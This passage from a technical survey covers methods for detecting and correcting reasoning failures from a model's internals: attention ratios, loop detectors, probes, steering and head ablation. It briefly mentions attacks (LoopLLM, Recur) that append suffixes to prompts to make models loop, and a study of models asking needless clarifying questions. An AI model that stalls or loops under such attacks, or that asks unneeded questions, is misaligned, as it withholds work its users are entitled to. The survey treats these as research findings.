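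Lookback Lens, which Yung-Sung Chuang and colleagues published in 2024, looks for claims that a supplied document does not support. For each head it computes

$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{context}}}{\bar{a}_{\text{context}} + \bar{a}_{\text{generated}}}$$

where each *ā* is the average weight per token. With the question as the context, the head at the colon scores 0.093 / (0.093 + 0.040), or 0.70. Counting the start marker as context would raise that to 0.85. A low ratio suggests that the model is continuing from its own words and neglecting the document. A logistic regression combines the ratios of all heads into one score. It detected unsupported claims about as well as a classifier with access to the full hidden states.

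Both detectors were trained on labelled examples, so they work without gold labels only at run time. Neither checks whether the source is correct, so a model that copies faithfully from a mistaken document would get a good lookback score. The ratio is also harder to interpret in a long reasoning trace, because the model often needs to attend to its own earlier text, such as when a step uses an intermediate result.

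### Four states of a reasoning trace

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, built a detector for traces that run on without getting anywhere. Their system, RADAR, sorts traces into four states:

- **Direct answering:** the model goes straight to an answer without reconsidering anything.
- **Effective reflection:** it reconsiders between one and five times, makes progress and finishes.
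- **Excessive reflection:** it reconsiders more than five times, after it already has a complete solution and with little new to add.
- **Persistent looping:** it repeats nearly the same words until it hits the length limit.

The labels describe how a trace runs and ignore whether its answer is right. A wrong answer can count as effective reflection.

RADAR follows two attention measurements as the text grows. The first is the share of the current token's attention that goes to the prompt, averaged over layers. The second compares what the model attends to in the prompt with what it attends to in its own text. For each word *v*, let *q<sub>P</sub>*(*v*) be its share of the attention within the prompt and *q<sub>G</sub>*(*v*) its share within the generated text. The similarity is

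$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v \left|q_P(v) - q_G(v)\right|$$

summed over words that occur in both. If "pens" and "cost" get 0.6 and 0.4 of the attention within the prompt but 0.2 and 0.8 within the generated text, the similarity is 0.6. A small classifier then estimates the state from the slope of the prompt share, the average similarity and the logarithm of the number of tokens so far.

Across five open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, RADAR identified the state correctly for 89.8% of traces on average. In the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the similarity averaged 0.81 for direct answering and 0.71 for effective reflection, compared with 0.12 for excessive reflection and 0.39 for looping. When Zhang and colleagues induced looping with LoopLLM, an attack that adds a disruptive suffix to the prompt, the repetition began on average at token 2,141, but the combined probability of the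 two runaway states had already passed 0.5 at token 997. A threshold of 0.9 would have delayed the trigger to token 2,461, after the loop had begun.

Some of this accuracy may come from recognising the type of prompt. In training, each state had its own source: school mathematics for direct answering, graduate-level science for effective reflection, and a different attack for each runaway state. Recur, the attack used for excessive reflection, sometimes failed, and the model finished normally. RADAR still classified most of those traces as excessive reflection, and classified only 18%, 0% and 0% of them correctly on three of the models. With Recur prompts, the probability passed 0.5 after 75 tokens, before the model could have reflected much. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attention pattern can persist without a visible loop, and they show one trace in which the model repeatedly questioned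 a correct total before stopping. RADAR also correctly identified every loop that arose from problems with a missing premise, a source absent from its training.

The classifier could also be using trace length as a shortcut, since length is one of its three inputs. Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary reasoning often runs past 1,500 tokens while many warnings come sooner, but testing a classifier given only the length would check this more directly.

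The definition of the prompt share is unclear too. The formula adds up attention to the generated text, but the description refers to attention to the prompt, and the results fit the description. Zhang and colleagues report that in GLM-4.7-Flash loops, the share after 4,000 generated tokens is 44 times what evenly spread attention would give. Attention to the generated text could reach that multiple only if the prompt were longer than 170,000 tokens. The measure also appears to include the first token. In the pens example, this would make the prompt's share 0.88, most of it on that token, a marker that carries no information.

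Unlike most studies of attention as a signal, this one also changed the attention weights. When RADAR detects a runaway state, it rescales the attention in selected layers towards the pattern of normal traces. This reduced looping from 37.0% to 27.2% on average, and raised accuracy on ordinary questions from 67.5% to 71.5% under lenient scoring. The drop in looping is causal evidence that the attention pattern helps to sustain loops. It is weaker evidence for using RADAR in practice, because simpler methods stopped more loops on the one model where Zhang and colleagues compared them, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation. RADAR reduced looping on that model from 56% to 40%, while steering activations reduced it to 37% without changing accuracy. Forbidding the model to repeat any three-token sequence eliminated loops but lowered accuracy by 8 points.

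### How the answer reads the trace

Reasoning models usually close their trace and then write a short answer. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, studied the attention from that answer back to the trace. For each answer token *i*, they computed the average position it attends to in a trace of *T* tokens, which they call the attention centroid:

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \frac{j}{T}\,\tilde{a}_{i,j}$$

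Rescaling makes the weights *ã* sum to one over the trace and excludes the first token of the prompt. With weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on a four-token trace, the centroid is 0.75, so this answer token attends mostly to the later part of the trace.

In correct GSM8K solutions, the centroid tended to move steadily from the start of the trace to the end as the answer progressed, while attention kept returning to a few important steps such as the constraints and the conclusion. In wrong solutions, it was more often scattered. Three annotators judged 200 random solutions by an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, and then a balanced set of 100:

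| | Orderly reading | Disorderly reading |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, correct | 159 | 12 |
| Random sample, wrong | 3 | 23 |
| Balanced sample, correct | 48 | 2 |
| Balanced sample, wrong | 4 | 46 |

The annotators disagreed on the other three solutions. A trigger based on disorderly reading would flag 23 of the 26 wrong solutions in the random sample and 12 of the 171 correct ones. About two-thirds of the flagged solutions would be wrong, compared with 96% in the balanced sample, where wrong solutions are more common.

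Those figures are good, but they come from people looking at attention maps, and an automatic trigger would need a score. Chen and colleagues define several, the simplest of which is the correlation between a token's position in the answer and its centroid. Scores like this need no labels, but others measure attention to good and bad steps and need a stronger model, such as GPT-5, to label the steps. Chen and colleagues used the scores to select training data and did not test them as failure detectors.

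The evidence is also correlational. When an answer restates a tidy solution step by step, attention tends to move through the trace in order, but a rambling trace has no clear order to follow. The attention pattern could therefore reflect disorder already visible in the text. On MATH-500, where traces are longer and contain more detours, the pattern was less regular even for correct solutions, so a threshold set on easy problems might flag too many hard ones.

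One unusual failure suggests that the pattern can reveal errors that the trace does not. In a problem about coloured cubes, the model wavered between 22 and 35, settled on the correct 35 and then gave a wrong answer. While it wrote that answer, the centroid moved back and forth within one region without advancing. A detector that checked only the trace's conclusion would have missed the error. Because the signal appears after the reasoning has finished, it can't redirect that reasoning, but it can trigger a second attempt at the answer.

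Chen and colleagues also tried to improve accuracy with steering. They averaged the activations of correct solutions with orderly reading, subtracted the average for wrong solutions with disorderly reading, and added the difference during generation. On GSM8K, this raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 85.8% to 88.1%, compared with 86.7% for a vector built from right and wrong solutions chosen at random. When they applied the vector only to the answer, accuracy was 86.6%. The 88.1% result does not isolate the effect of reading order, because the vector was active throughout generation, they did not edit attention weights directly, and the two groups of solutions differed in correctness as well as in reading pattern.

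### Attention before the reasoning starts

A trigger can also use attention before the model starts reasoning, to decide whether it should. Cho, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Maps Know When to Think*, tested this with models that are given an image and a description and must outline the described object. Step-by-step reasoning helps with some of these requests and harms others, because it can lead the model to abandon a correct first answer.

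Cho and colleagues take the attention from a special start token to the image tokens, average it over heads, and compute its entropy. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, the model reasons before answering. Otherwise, its attention is already concentrated on one area, so it answers directly.

Cho and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold using 1,000 image-description pairs, without outlines of the correct objects. They picked the three layers in which entropy varied most across pairs. They then sorted the 1,000 entropies, which gave an S-shaped curve, and put the threshold at the second bend. Calculating the threshold this way required no labels, but the choice of the second bend was less independent of them, because Cho and colleagues describe it as empirical and compared the options by accuracy on labelled data.

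Qwen2.5VL-7B was run on every held-out image with and without reasoning, and each outline it produced was scored by its overlap with the correct one. Attention entropy predicted whether reasoning would improve the overlap with an AUROC of 0.87. Large objects spread attention more widely, but controlling for object size barely weakened the relation between entropy and benefit (the rank correlation went from 0.60 to 0.57). For a trigger, predicting whether reasoning will help is more useful than predicting whether the answer is correct.

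On the test images, the average overlap score was 58.0 without reasoning, 60.7 with reasoning every time and 64.0 with the entropy trigger. The trigger turned on reasoning in about 35% of cases and cut the time per image from 9.9 to 4.4 seconds. Setting the threshold at the median entropy lowered the score to 61.9. These results include no second attempts. Cho and colleagues also tested a fallback that switches modes when the output is invalid, which raised the score to 64.6. With the fallback, the system beat the better of always or never reasoning by 1.3 points on each of two broader image benchmarks.

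Images may be an unusually favourable case because the model has to locate something in the picture, and its attention weights show fairly directly which region it is focusing on. A word problem has no equally clear location for the answer, so the result may not carry over to reasoning about text.

### What attention weights leave out

Even if attention weights perfectly recorded what the model reads, they would not show how it uses that information. The head in the pens example puts equal weight on "3" and "4", the numbers it needs, but the model could still wrongly add them and write 7. A trigger based on attention to the question would not fire on this error.

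A large attention mass on the reasoning trace is poor evidence that the trace determined the answer. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed two small reasoning models through reinforcement learning. They measured transparency rather than correctness, testing how well another model could identify from the traces what had influenced the answers. Traces were more informative when attention to the prompt was higher, but often less informative when attention from the answer to the trace was higher. Xiong and colleagues do not attribute the improvement in informativeness to answers depending more on the reasoning.

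The findings on constraint tokens, lookback ratios, reading order and attention entropy are all correlational. They can support a trigger, because a signal can predict a failure without causing it. They don't show that making the model attend to the right place would make its answer correct. Of the researchers cited here, only Zhang and colleagues edited attention weights to test the effect, and they studied looping, not errors in general.

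### Attention-head outputs

Some methods with "attention" in their names never read the weights. They use a head's output, which also depends on the content it reads:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\,v_j$$

Each *v<sub>j</sub>* is a value vector, computed from the residual stream at position *j* with another learned matrix. The attention weights determine how much each value vector contributes to the head's output. Two heads with identical weights can therefore pass on different information, and a large weight on a token with a tiny value vector contributes almost nothing. The head's output is a vector of perhaps 128 numbers, so turning it into a score requires a learned direction, as in a probe. A method that uses this output loses the main advantage of attention weights, which is that a person can read them directly.

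Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, built a trigger on these outputs called MAGS. It learns for each head how outputs differ between right and wrong solutions:

1. The model solves each training problem up to eight times. Only problems with at least one right and one wrong solution are kept.
2. For each problem, MAGS subtracts the head's average output on right solutions from its average on wrong ones. Working within a problem removes differences due to topic or difficulty.
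3. It finds the few directions that account for most of these differences. They form the rows of a matrix *B*, the error subspace.
4. During generation, it measures how far the head's output *a* has moved along those directions from *μ*, the average output on correct solutions: *d* = ‖*B*(*a* − *μ*)‖².
5. If *d* exceeds a threshold, it removes some or all of that movement: *a* becomes *a* − *αB*<sup>⊤</sup>*B*(*a* − *μ*), with *α* between 0 and 1.

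Suppose each output has two numbers, the error direction lies along the first, *μ* = (1, 1) and *a* = (3, 2). Then *d* = 4. If the threshold is 2.5 and *α* = 1, the trigger fires and the output becomes (1, 2). The second number does not change because the error direction has no component along it.

The threshold is a percentile of the scores on correct solutions, so MAGS must sometimes trigger on correct work. At the 99th percentile, it would trigger about ten times per head in a correct solution of 1,000 tokens. The signal is also modest. Li and colleagues scored each head in four layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by its highest *d* over a whole trace, and picked out heads with an AUROC above 0.65. Part of this signal could come from wrong solutions being longer, as with rises in entropy.

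MAGS had the highest accuracy, or tied for it, in all eight combinations of two models and four mathematics and coding benchmarks. On MATH-500, it raised Llama's accuracy from 47.8% to 53.0%, while methods that steer in a fixed direction reached at most 50.6%. The contrast was clearest with Gemma on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where MAGS raised accuracy from 56.0% to 60.4% and the two fixed-direction methods lowered it to 46.3% and 51.8%. This fits the argument that constant steering damages steps that were already right.

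The evidence for the trigger itself is weaker. The 95% confidence intervals for MAGS and the unsteered model overlap on every benchmark. On MATH-500, Llama scored 53.0% at full strength and between 49.2% and 50.2% at the weaker settings. Steering one head gave the same scores as steering three at the two strengths where Li and colleagues report both, which suggests that the extra heads contributed little. Applying the same correction at random times would show whether the timing of MAGS's interventions matters.

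### Switching off heads that promote errors

*Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses interventions to find which attention heads contribute to errors. Its seven tasks, such as multiplying long numbers or tracking a state through up to 50 actions, repeat a simple operation many times. Accuracy drops as the number of steps grows, and the extra errors are mostly of one or two kinds. In the 50-action task, 78.6% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's errors came from recalling the wrong name.

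The researchers set one head's output to zero at every position and measured how the prediction changed at the tokens where such errors happen. Some heads in the early layers were essential to both correct and wrong predictions. Among the remaining heads, those that supported correct predictions hardly overlapped with those that supported wrong ones, the erroneous processing heads. In the state-tracking task, switching off any one of the four strongest erroneous processing heads raised the average probability of the correct token by about 0.6 on the wrong predictions. In new samples from that task and from multiplication, switching off a single head corrected many wrong predictions and left the correct ones largely intact.

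The effect of switching off heads is much stronger evidence of causation than a correlation with attention weights. However, zeroing a head's output puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, and this disturbance could cause some of the effect. Two comparisons make it less likely that the disturbance explains the whole effect. Switching off randomly chosen candidate heads worked less well than switching off selected ones, and blocking the model's top-ranked token made multiplication worse.

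TCR, the system built on this finding, intervenes when next-token entropy exceeds a fixed threshold, so it does not use attention to decide when to act. A half-billion-parameter model then takes the text so far and selects three attention heads from a list of eight to ten. TCR switches off each head in turn and takes a majority vote over the three resulting next-token predictions. Training the selector required known errors and their correct tokens. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, switching off the selector's first choice corrected the error 79.6% of the time on familiar tasks and 53.4% on two new ones.

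Li and colleagues also ran TCR with an oracle trigger that knew exactly where the errors were. Average accuracy over the seven tasks was as follows:

| Model | No intervention | Entropy trigger | Oracle trigger | Share of oracle's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% | 35% |
| Phi-3 | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% | 52% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% | 29% |

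Using entropy to time the intervention achieved between about a third and a half of what the same action could achieve with perfect timing, so a better signal would be useful here. But on multiplication, LLaMA3-8B scored 0% both without intervention and with perfect timing. Switching off faulty heads can help only when they are suppressing a correct computation.

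## Linear probes on the residual stream

The residual stream collects the output of every attention head and feed-forward block, so a detector that reads it can use all of these outputs at once. A linear probe learns from examples which combination of values in the residual stream indicates a failure.

### Building a probe

A developer who wants a probe for wrong final answers usually takes five steps:

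1. Have the model solve several hundred problems or more, and save its residual vectors.
2. Choose a layer and a token position. Common positions are the last token of the question, the end of a reasoning step and the last token of the answer.
3. Compare each final answer with the answer key, and label the trace 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the vector.
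5. Test the result on problems that played no part in the earlier steps.

For a residual vector *x*, rescaled so that each number has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the probe's score is *p* = σ(*w*<sup>⊤</sup>*x* + *b*). Fitting means finding the weights *w* and offset *b* that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right] + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

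where *y<sub>i</sub>* is the label of trace *i*. The sum penalises confident mistakes, and the last term penalises large weights. The penalty matters because a probe with 2,048 weights can generally fit 200 traces perfectly, whatever their labels. If the vector had only two numbers, 1.5 and −0.5, with weights of 0.8 and 0.4 and an offset of −0.2, the total would be 0.8 and the score 0.69.

The developer uses gold labels at step 3, and usually again to choose the layer and set the threshold. Goel and colleagues fitted two probes at every layer, one for the last token and one for the average over all tokens, and kept the probe with the highest AUROC. For a 36-layer model, this means 74 probes, counting the embeddings as a layer. The best of 74 scores tends to slightly overstate the probe's performance, so the final test needs problems that weren't used to fit or choose the probe.

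If traces are labelled by their final answer, a probe that reads the third step learns to predict whether the trace reaches a wrong answer, not whether the third step is wrong. Labelling each step avoids this but takes more work. In *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and Hong (2025) took worked solutions from GSM8K and had GPT-4o write faulty versions of individual steps, which gave them 8,000 labelled examples. Their best classifiers, which read attention-head outputs instead of the residual stream, distinguished right from wrong steps with up to 85% accuracy. Since the right steps came from the dataset and the wrong ones from GPT-4o, some of that accuracy could reflect a difference in writing style.

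### Contrast-consistent search

Some methods replace the correctness label with something a developer can compute. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. CCS writes out each yes-no question in a set with both answers, for example "Does 3 × 4 equal 12? Yes" and "Does 3 × 4 equal 12? No". The model reads both versions, and CCS saves a vector for each.

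The most obvious difference between the two vectors is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector and does the same for "No". It then fits a probe that gives the two versions probabilities *p*<sup>+</sup> and *p*<sup>−</sup> of being true, and minimises

$$\left[p^{+} - (1 - p^{-})\right]^2 + \min(p^{+}, p^{-})^2$$

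averaged over all questions. The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own output probabilities gave 67.2% after an adjustment for their bias towards one answer. A probe trained on labels gave 83.7%, about 12 points more than CCS, which uses no labels. CCS may also help detect errors that the output hides. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading prompt had little effect on most of the other models.

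The method relies on a strong assumption about what the probe will find. A probe that gives 0.1 to true statements and 0.9 to false ones has the same loss as one that does the reverse, so training does not determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both directions and reported the higher accuracy, which requires labels, but they also describe a way to choose the direction without labels.

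A more serious problem is that the two versions of each pair differ in other properties besides truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) argues that arbitrary features can satisfy the same consistency condition, so the method finds whichever is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) also points out that the method assumes the model's knowledge is the most prominent difference left once the yes-no difference is removed. To use CCS on a reasoning trace, a developer would have to turn the answer into a yes-no claim, run the model on both versions, and check on some labelled cases that the probe detects correctness.

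### Semantic entropy probes

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) replace the correctness label with a measure of how much the model's answers vary in meaning. They sample ten answers to each training question, and a second language model groups answers that imply each other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" go in the same group. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the distribution of answers across these groups. If seven answers mean Paris, two mean Lyon and one means Nice, it is 0.80 nats.

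They then split the questions into a high-entropy and a low-entropy group, with the boundary set so that entropy varies as little as possible within each group. A logistic regression is trained to predict the group from one residual vector, taken either just before the model starts its answer or at the answer's last token. The ten samples are needed only for training, and a probe at the earlier position can flag a high-entropy question before the model has written anything.

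Kossen and colleagues argue that semantic entropy should be easier to read from a model than correctness, because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts outside it. Consistent with this, semantic entropy probes detected wrong answers on new question sets better than probes trained on correctness did, but worse than methods that sample ten answers for each question.

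A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has a semantic entropy of zero, so training labels that question as safe. The probe therefore learns to miss the same repeated errors that sampling misses, and its only advantage is that it avoids the computation of sampling. The experiments also used factual questions with answers of at most a sentence. Sampling ten long solutions to a mathematics problem would take far more computation, and comparing their final answers would ignore most of their content.

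### Activation spikes in STARS

Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering*, do without a trained probe. Their system, STARS, measures how far the residual vector *h* moves from one token to the next:

$$S_t = \frac{\lVert h_t - h_{t-1}\rVert}{\lVert h_{t-1}\rVert}$$

A spike is a value above the median plus *k* times the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median). With a median of 0.8, a deviation of 0.1 and *k* = 4, the threshold is 1.2. STARS reads the layer where spikes stand out most from the background. This procedure requires no correctness labels, but it also doesn't measure correctness.

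Lee and colleagues inspected 151 spikes by hand. In 72.8% of cases the model was making an ordinary transition, such as starting a calculation, and the rest came with hesitation or repetition. Intervening on every spike would therefore mostly interrupt sound reasoning. STARS intervenes only if the latest movement also sharply reverses the direction of the previous one. It then compares the current vector with those it saved at earlier reversals. If one is very similar, STARS treats this as a loop and inserts a sentence telling the model that its reasoning is repeating. Otherwise, it inserts a sentence asking the model to check its new direction.

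STARS raised average accuracy in 16 of 18 combinations of three models and six benchmarks, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in one. On ConditionedMath, which adds unexpected conditions to familiar problems, it raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 48.1% to 54.6%, and the model generated 14% fewer tokens. Many of the other gains were within the variation between runs.

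When Lee and colleagues turned off the loop check, accuracy fell in all three models, by 4 to 6 points on AIME 2025 and by 1 to 3 points on ConditionedMath. Matching the message to the diagnosis made little difference in the only test of it, where the DeepSeek model still scored 53.9% on ConditionedMath with the two messages swapped. Treating a spike as a sign that the model had finished was much worse, and stopping at spikes where the next token had a probability above 0.9 lowered accuracy to 33.1%. The spikes seem to mark moments when an interruption can help, but they do not show whether anything is wrong or what the problem is.

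### What the model knows

Probe-based triggers usually rely on the assumption that if a linear probe can read a property from the residual stream, the model represents that property and uses it.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that activations hold information missing from the output probabilities. They had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then rate each answer on a ten-level scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They took the residual vector at the line break right after the answer, before the request for a rating.

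They then used variance partitioning to measure how much of the variation in the ratings each source of information could explain. A regression on six summaries of the answer's token probabilities explained 10%, and adding the residual vector at layer 40 explained a further 38%. The 38% excludes anything the probabilities already explained. In a separate regression in the same study, the vector explained about 75% in total, which is hard to reconcile with the 48% that the two sources explained together. By either measure, the vector explains much more of the variation than the probabilities do.

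However, the ratings are the model's stated confidence in its answer, and they can be wrong. In this experiment they separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71, while the average log-probability of the answer's tokens reached 0.75. The additional information in the activations therefore helps predict stated confidence, but it does not necessarily help a trigger detect errors. Kumaran and colleagues also trained probes on correctness, but their variance partitioning covered only stated confidence.

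*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) gives a different reason for caution. In the experiment, five models received requests such as "Ship the Sam draft now", each with a list of three items, and had to either act or ask a question. They often asked which draft the user meant even when only one was addressed to Sam. At the best layers, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted whether the model would ask an unnecessary question almost perfectly, with an AUROC between 0.997 and 1.

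They then trained a classifier on the prompt alone, using word counts, the attributes and position of the right item, and the number of similar items. On Qwen2.5-3B it scored between 0.93 and 0.99. The models always chose their most probable next token, so the prompt fully determined the reply, and a good enough classifier could in principle predict the reply from the prompt alone. The probe's near-perfect score is therefore weak evidence that it found anything beyond the contents of the prompt. Zavattari and colleagues draw the same conclusion and base their claims on interventions instead.

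The same problem affects correctness probes. Long problems with many numbers are harder, and a residual vector encodes a lot about the length and content of the text. A probe could therefore learn to recognise hard problems and predict failure fairly well, even if the model had no internal sign that this particular solution had gone wrong.

### What the model uses

Zavattari and colleagues also trained a probe to detect whether the request was ambiguous. For four of the five models, in most cases where the model had asked an unnecessary question, the probe classified the request as unambiguous with high confidence. This is usually interpreted as evidence that the model internally represented the request as clear.

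To test whether the models used this information, the researchers changed only the residual vector's component along the probe's direction, until the probe indicated a very clear request. If the decision to ask depended on that direction, the questions should have disappeared, but at most 1 of 74 did in Qwen2.5-3B and none of 76 in Gemma-2-2B. Both properties were easy to read with a probe, but moving the vector along the direction that separated asking from acting had a much larger effect, turning 72% to 100% of unnecessary questions into actions, depending on the model.

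Phi-4's unnecessary questions, unlike those of the other four models, seem to have reflected real uncertainty. The ambiguity probe placed requests much closer to the boundary when Phi-4 asked an unnecessary question than when it acted.

A property can also be readable at a token or layer where steering has no effect. Kumaran and colleagues could read the upcoming rating from both the line break after the answer and the next token, but steering changed the rating only at the line break. Zavattari and colleagues could predict Qwen's decision well before layer 20, but steering along the decision direction had no effect at layer 20. At layer 28, it reversed 97% of the unnecessary questions.

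So in several measured cases, a probe can read information from the residual stream that the model does not use. The probe can still serve as a warning, as attention weights can, but it may not help a developer correct the error by steering along its direction.

### Detecting an error without predicting failure

Goel and colleagues tested how well a probe for one property can predict another. They generated 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps and made 900 corrupted versions, each with one wrong intermediate result. The five kinds of error were a result off by one, the wrong operation, the wrong unit, a result ten times too large, and a percentage confused with its remainder. The clean and corrupted versions of a problem share the same question, so the probe could not succeed by detecting which problems were hard.

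| Model | Detecting the planted error | Predicting that it changes the answer | Best output-probability score, detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.49 | 0.574 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.997 | 0.53 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.51 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.993 | 0.47 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 0.989 | 0.50 | 0.694 |

The detection result held up in two checks. Keeping all versions of a problem on the same side of the training-test split changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. Probes trained on four kinds of error detected the fifth with an AUROC above 0.91, whichever kind was left out, in every model.

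Neither check rules out that the probe mainly detects unusual text. Goel and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because a probe on the last token scores exactly 0.5 before the first layer. But the vector there holds only the last token's embedding, which is uninformative if every prompt ends the same way. When they averaged over all tokens instead, the probe reached about 0.91 before the first layer, where the vector reflects only which tokens occur and how often. That is a high text baseline. The later layers evidently add something, but much less than the rise from 0.5 to 0.99 suggests.

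The comparison with output probabilities has a weakness too. The highest entropy in a trace scored exactly 0.5 for the two Llama models, both for detecting errors and for predicting failures. A constant value would also score 0.5, so the measurement may be faulty.

The near-chance values in the middle column are the main finding. Traces in which the model overcame the planted error got about the same probe scores as traces in which the error spoiled the answer. This makes sense because Goel and colleagues trained the probe to detect errors, and every trace in that comparison contains one, so they all get a high score. Before the main runs, they had predicted that a score that stayed high over several steps would reveal a coming failure better than a single peak, but neither measure separated the two groups.

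The study counted a corrupted trace as a failure only if the model had solved the clean version of the problem. By its formula, all other corrupted traces count as non-failures, including those on problems that the model got wrong even without a planted error. Since the models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, such traces would make up most of the comparison group. The result shows that this probe could not pick out the harmful errors, but a probe trained on outcomes might still work. The one from Yuan and colleagues reached 0.95 on a different set of problems.

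Goel and colleagues then used the probe as a trigger with three different actions. One added an instruction to recheck the work. Another deleted the previous step and had the model redo it. The last, branch and pick, sampled four versions of the next step and kept the one with the lowest error score. On 65 corrupted traces with Qwen2.5-3B, the results were:

| Planted error | Traces | Redo the step: repaired / broken | Branch and pick: repaired / broken |
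|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 16 | 7 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Off by one | 13 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 0 |
| Ten times too large | 9 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 0 |
| Wrong operation | 16 | 5 / 4 | 1 / 0 |
| Wrong percentage | 11 | 2 / 4 | 0 / 1 |
| Total | 65 | 21 / 16 | 4 / 1 |

The instruction to recheck changed no answers on these traces, although according to the study's abstract it broke about as many as it repaired. Branch and pick was the safest action. On Llama-3.1-8B it repaired four answers and broke none, but it took about ten times as much compute. On Qwen, redoing the step had a net gain of five answers, compared with three for branch and pick. But it broke 16 answers, probably a very large share of those that were right to begin with. If accuracy on these traces was anywhere near the 23–31% on clean problems, only about 15 to 20 answers were right before the step was redone.

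Redoing the step removed most of the detected errors, reducing the share of corrupted traces on which the probe fired from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not improve to match. Goel and colleagues infer that the probe may not be detecting what makes the answer wrong. The model's low ability also explains part of the result, because even a perfect repair would only have returned the model to a problem it usually fails.

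### Controls for a probe result

Training a probe on shuffled labels shows how much of its score comes from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang introduced the idea in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), giving the probe a task with random labels that it could solve only by memorising. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the resulting measure, selectivity, as the real-task score minus the control-task score. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for whether a count was odd or even scored at least 99.97%, while probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, so the real score did not come from memorising.

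If late steps fail more often than early ones, a probe could score well just by detecting position in the trace. Shuffling all the labels at once would not reveal this, because it also breaks the link between position and label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) therefore shuffles labels only among vectors from the same position. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a reasoning chain into another run will lead to success, which is more likely for early positions. The real probes beat the shuffled controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B, so they had learned more than position.

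A full shuffle misses cues in the text for the same reason. The agent study's standard checks included shuffled labels, but the comparison with a prompt-only classifier showed how little the probe's score proved. For a reasoning trace, the equivalent is a pair of classifiers, one given the text of the problem and the trace so far, and the other given only the number of tokens. The relevant figure is how far the probe outperforms the better of the two. If the margin is small, the developer can use the text classifier, which doesn't require access to the model's internals.

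The training and test sets must also contain different problems. Suppose a model attempts each of 50 problems eight times and nearly always fails some of them. If a developer splits the 400 traces at random, most test traces will come from problems that also appear in the training set, and the probe can score well by recognising the problem. Splitting by problem prevents this. The probe can still score well by recognising hard problems in general, so a stricter test compares right and wrong attempts at the same problem. A probe that can't separate those may be useful for deciding which problems to hand over, but not for deciding which attempt to interrupt.

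Any claim that the model uses what the probe reads needs a causal test, usually moving the vector along the probe's direction and comparing the effect with that of an equal movement in a random direction. The agent study fell somewhat short of this because its largest effects, 72–100%, came from moving the vector well beyond its normal range for acting, while it tested random directions only with a milder procedure. Under the milder procedure, moving along the probe's direction reversed 12–20% of unnecessary questions in four models and 75% in Phi-4, while random directions at the same layers reversed none. The effect is therefore real, but much smaller when both directions are tested the same way.

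Even a strong effect does not prove that the direction's label is correct. In Gemma, Zavattari and colleagues also tried a direction derived from instructions to always or never ask questions. With the milder procedure, this direction reversed all 76 unnecessary questions, while the probe's own direction reversed 9.

A null result from removing a direction is just as hard to interpret, because the model may encode the same information along other directions. According to the subtitle of *Refit the Probe*, ablating a single direction is not a test of necessity. Training a new probe after the removal shows whether the information remains.

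## Combining attention, confidence and probes in one trigger

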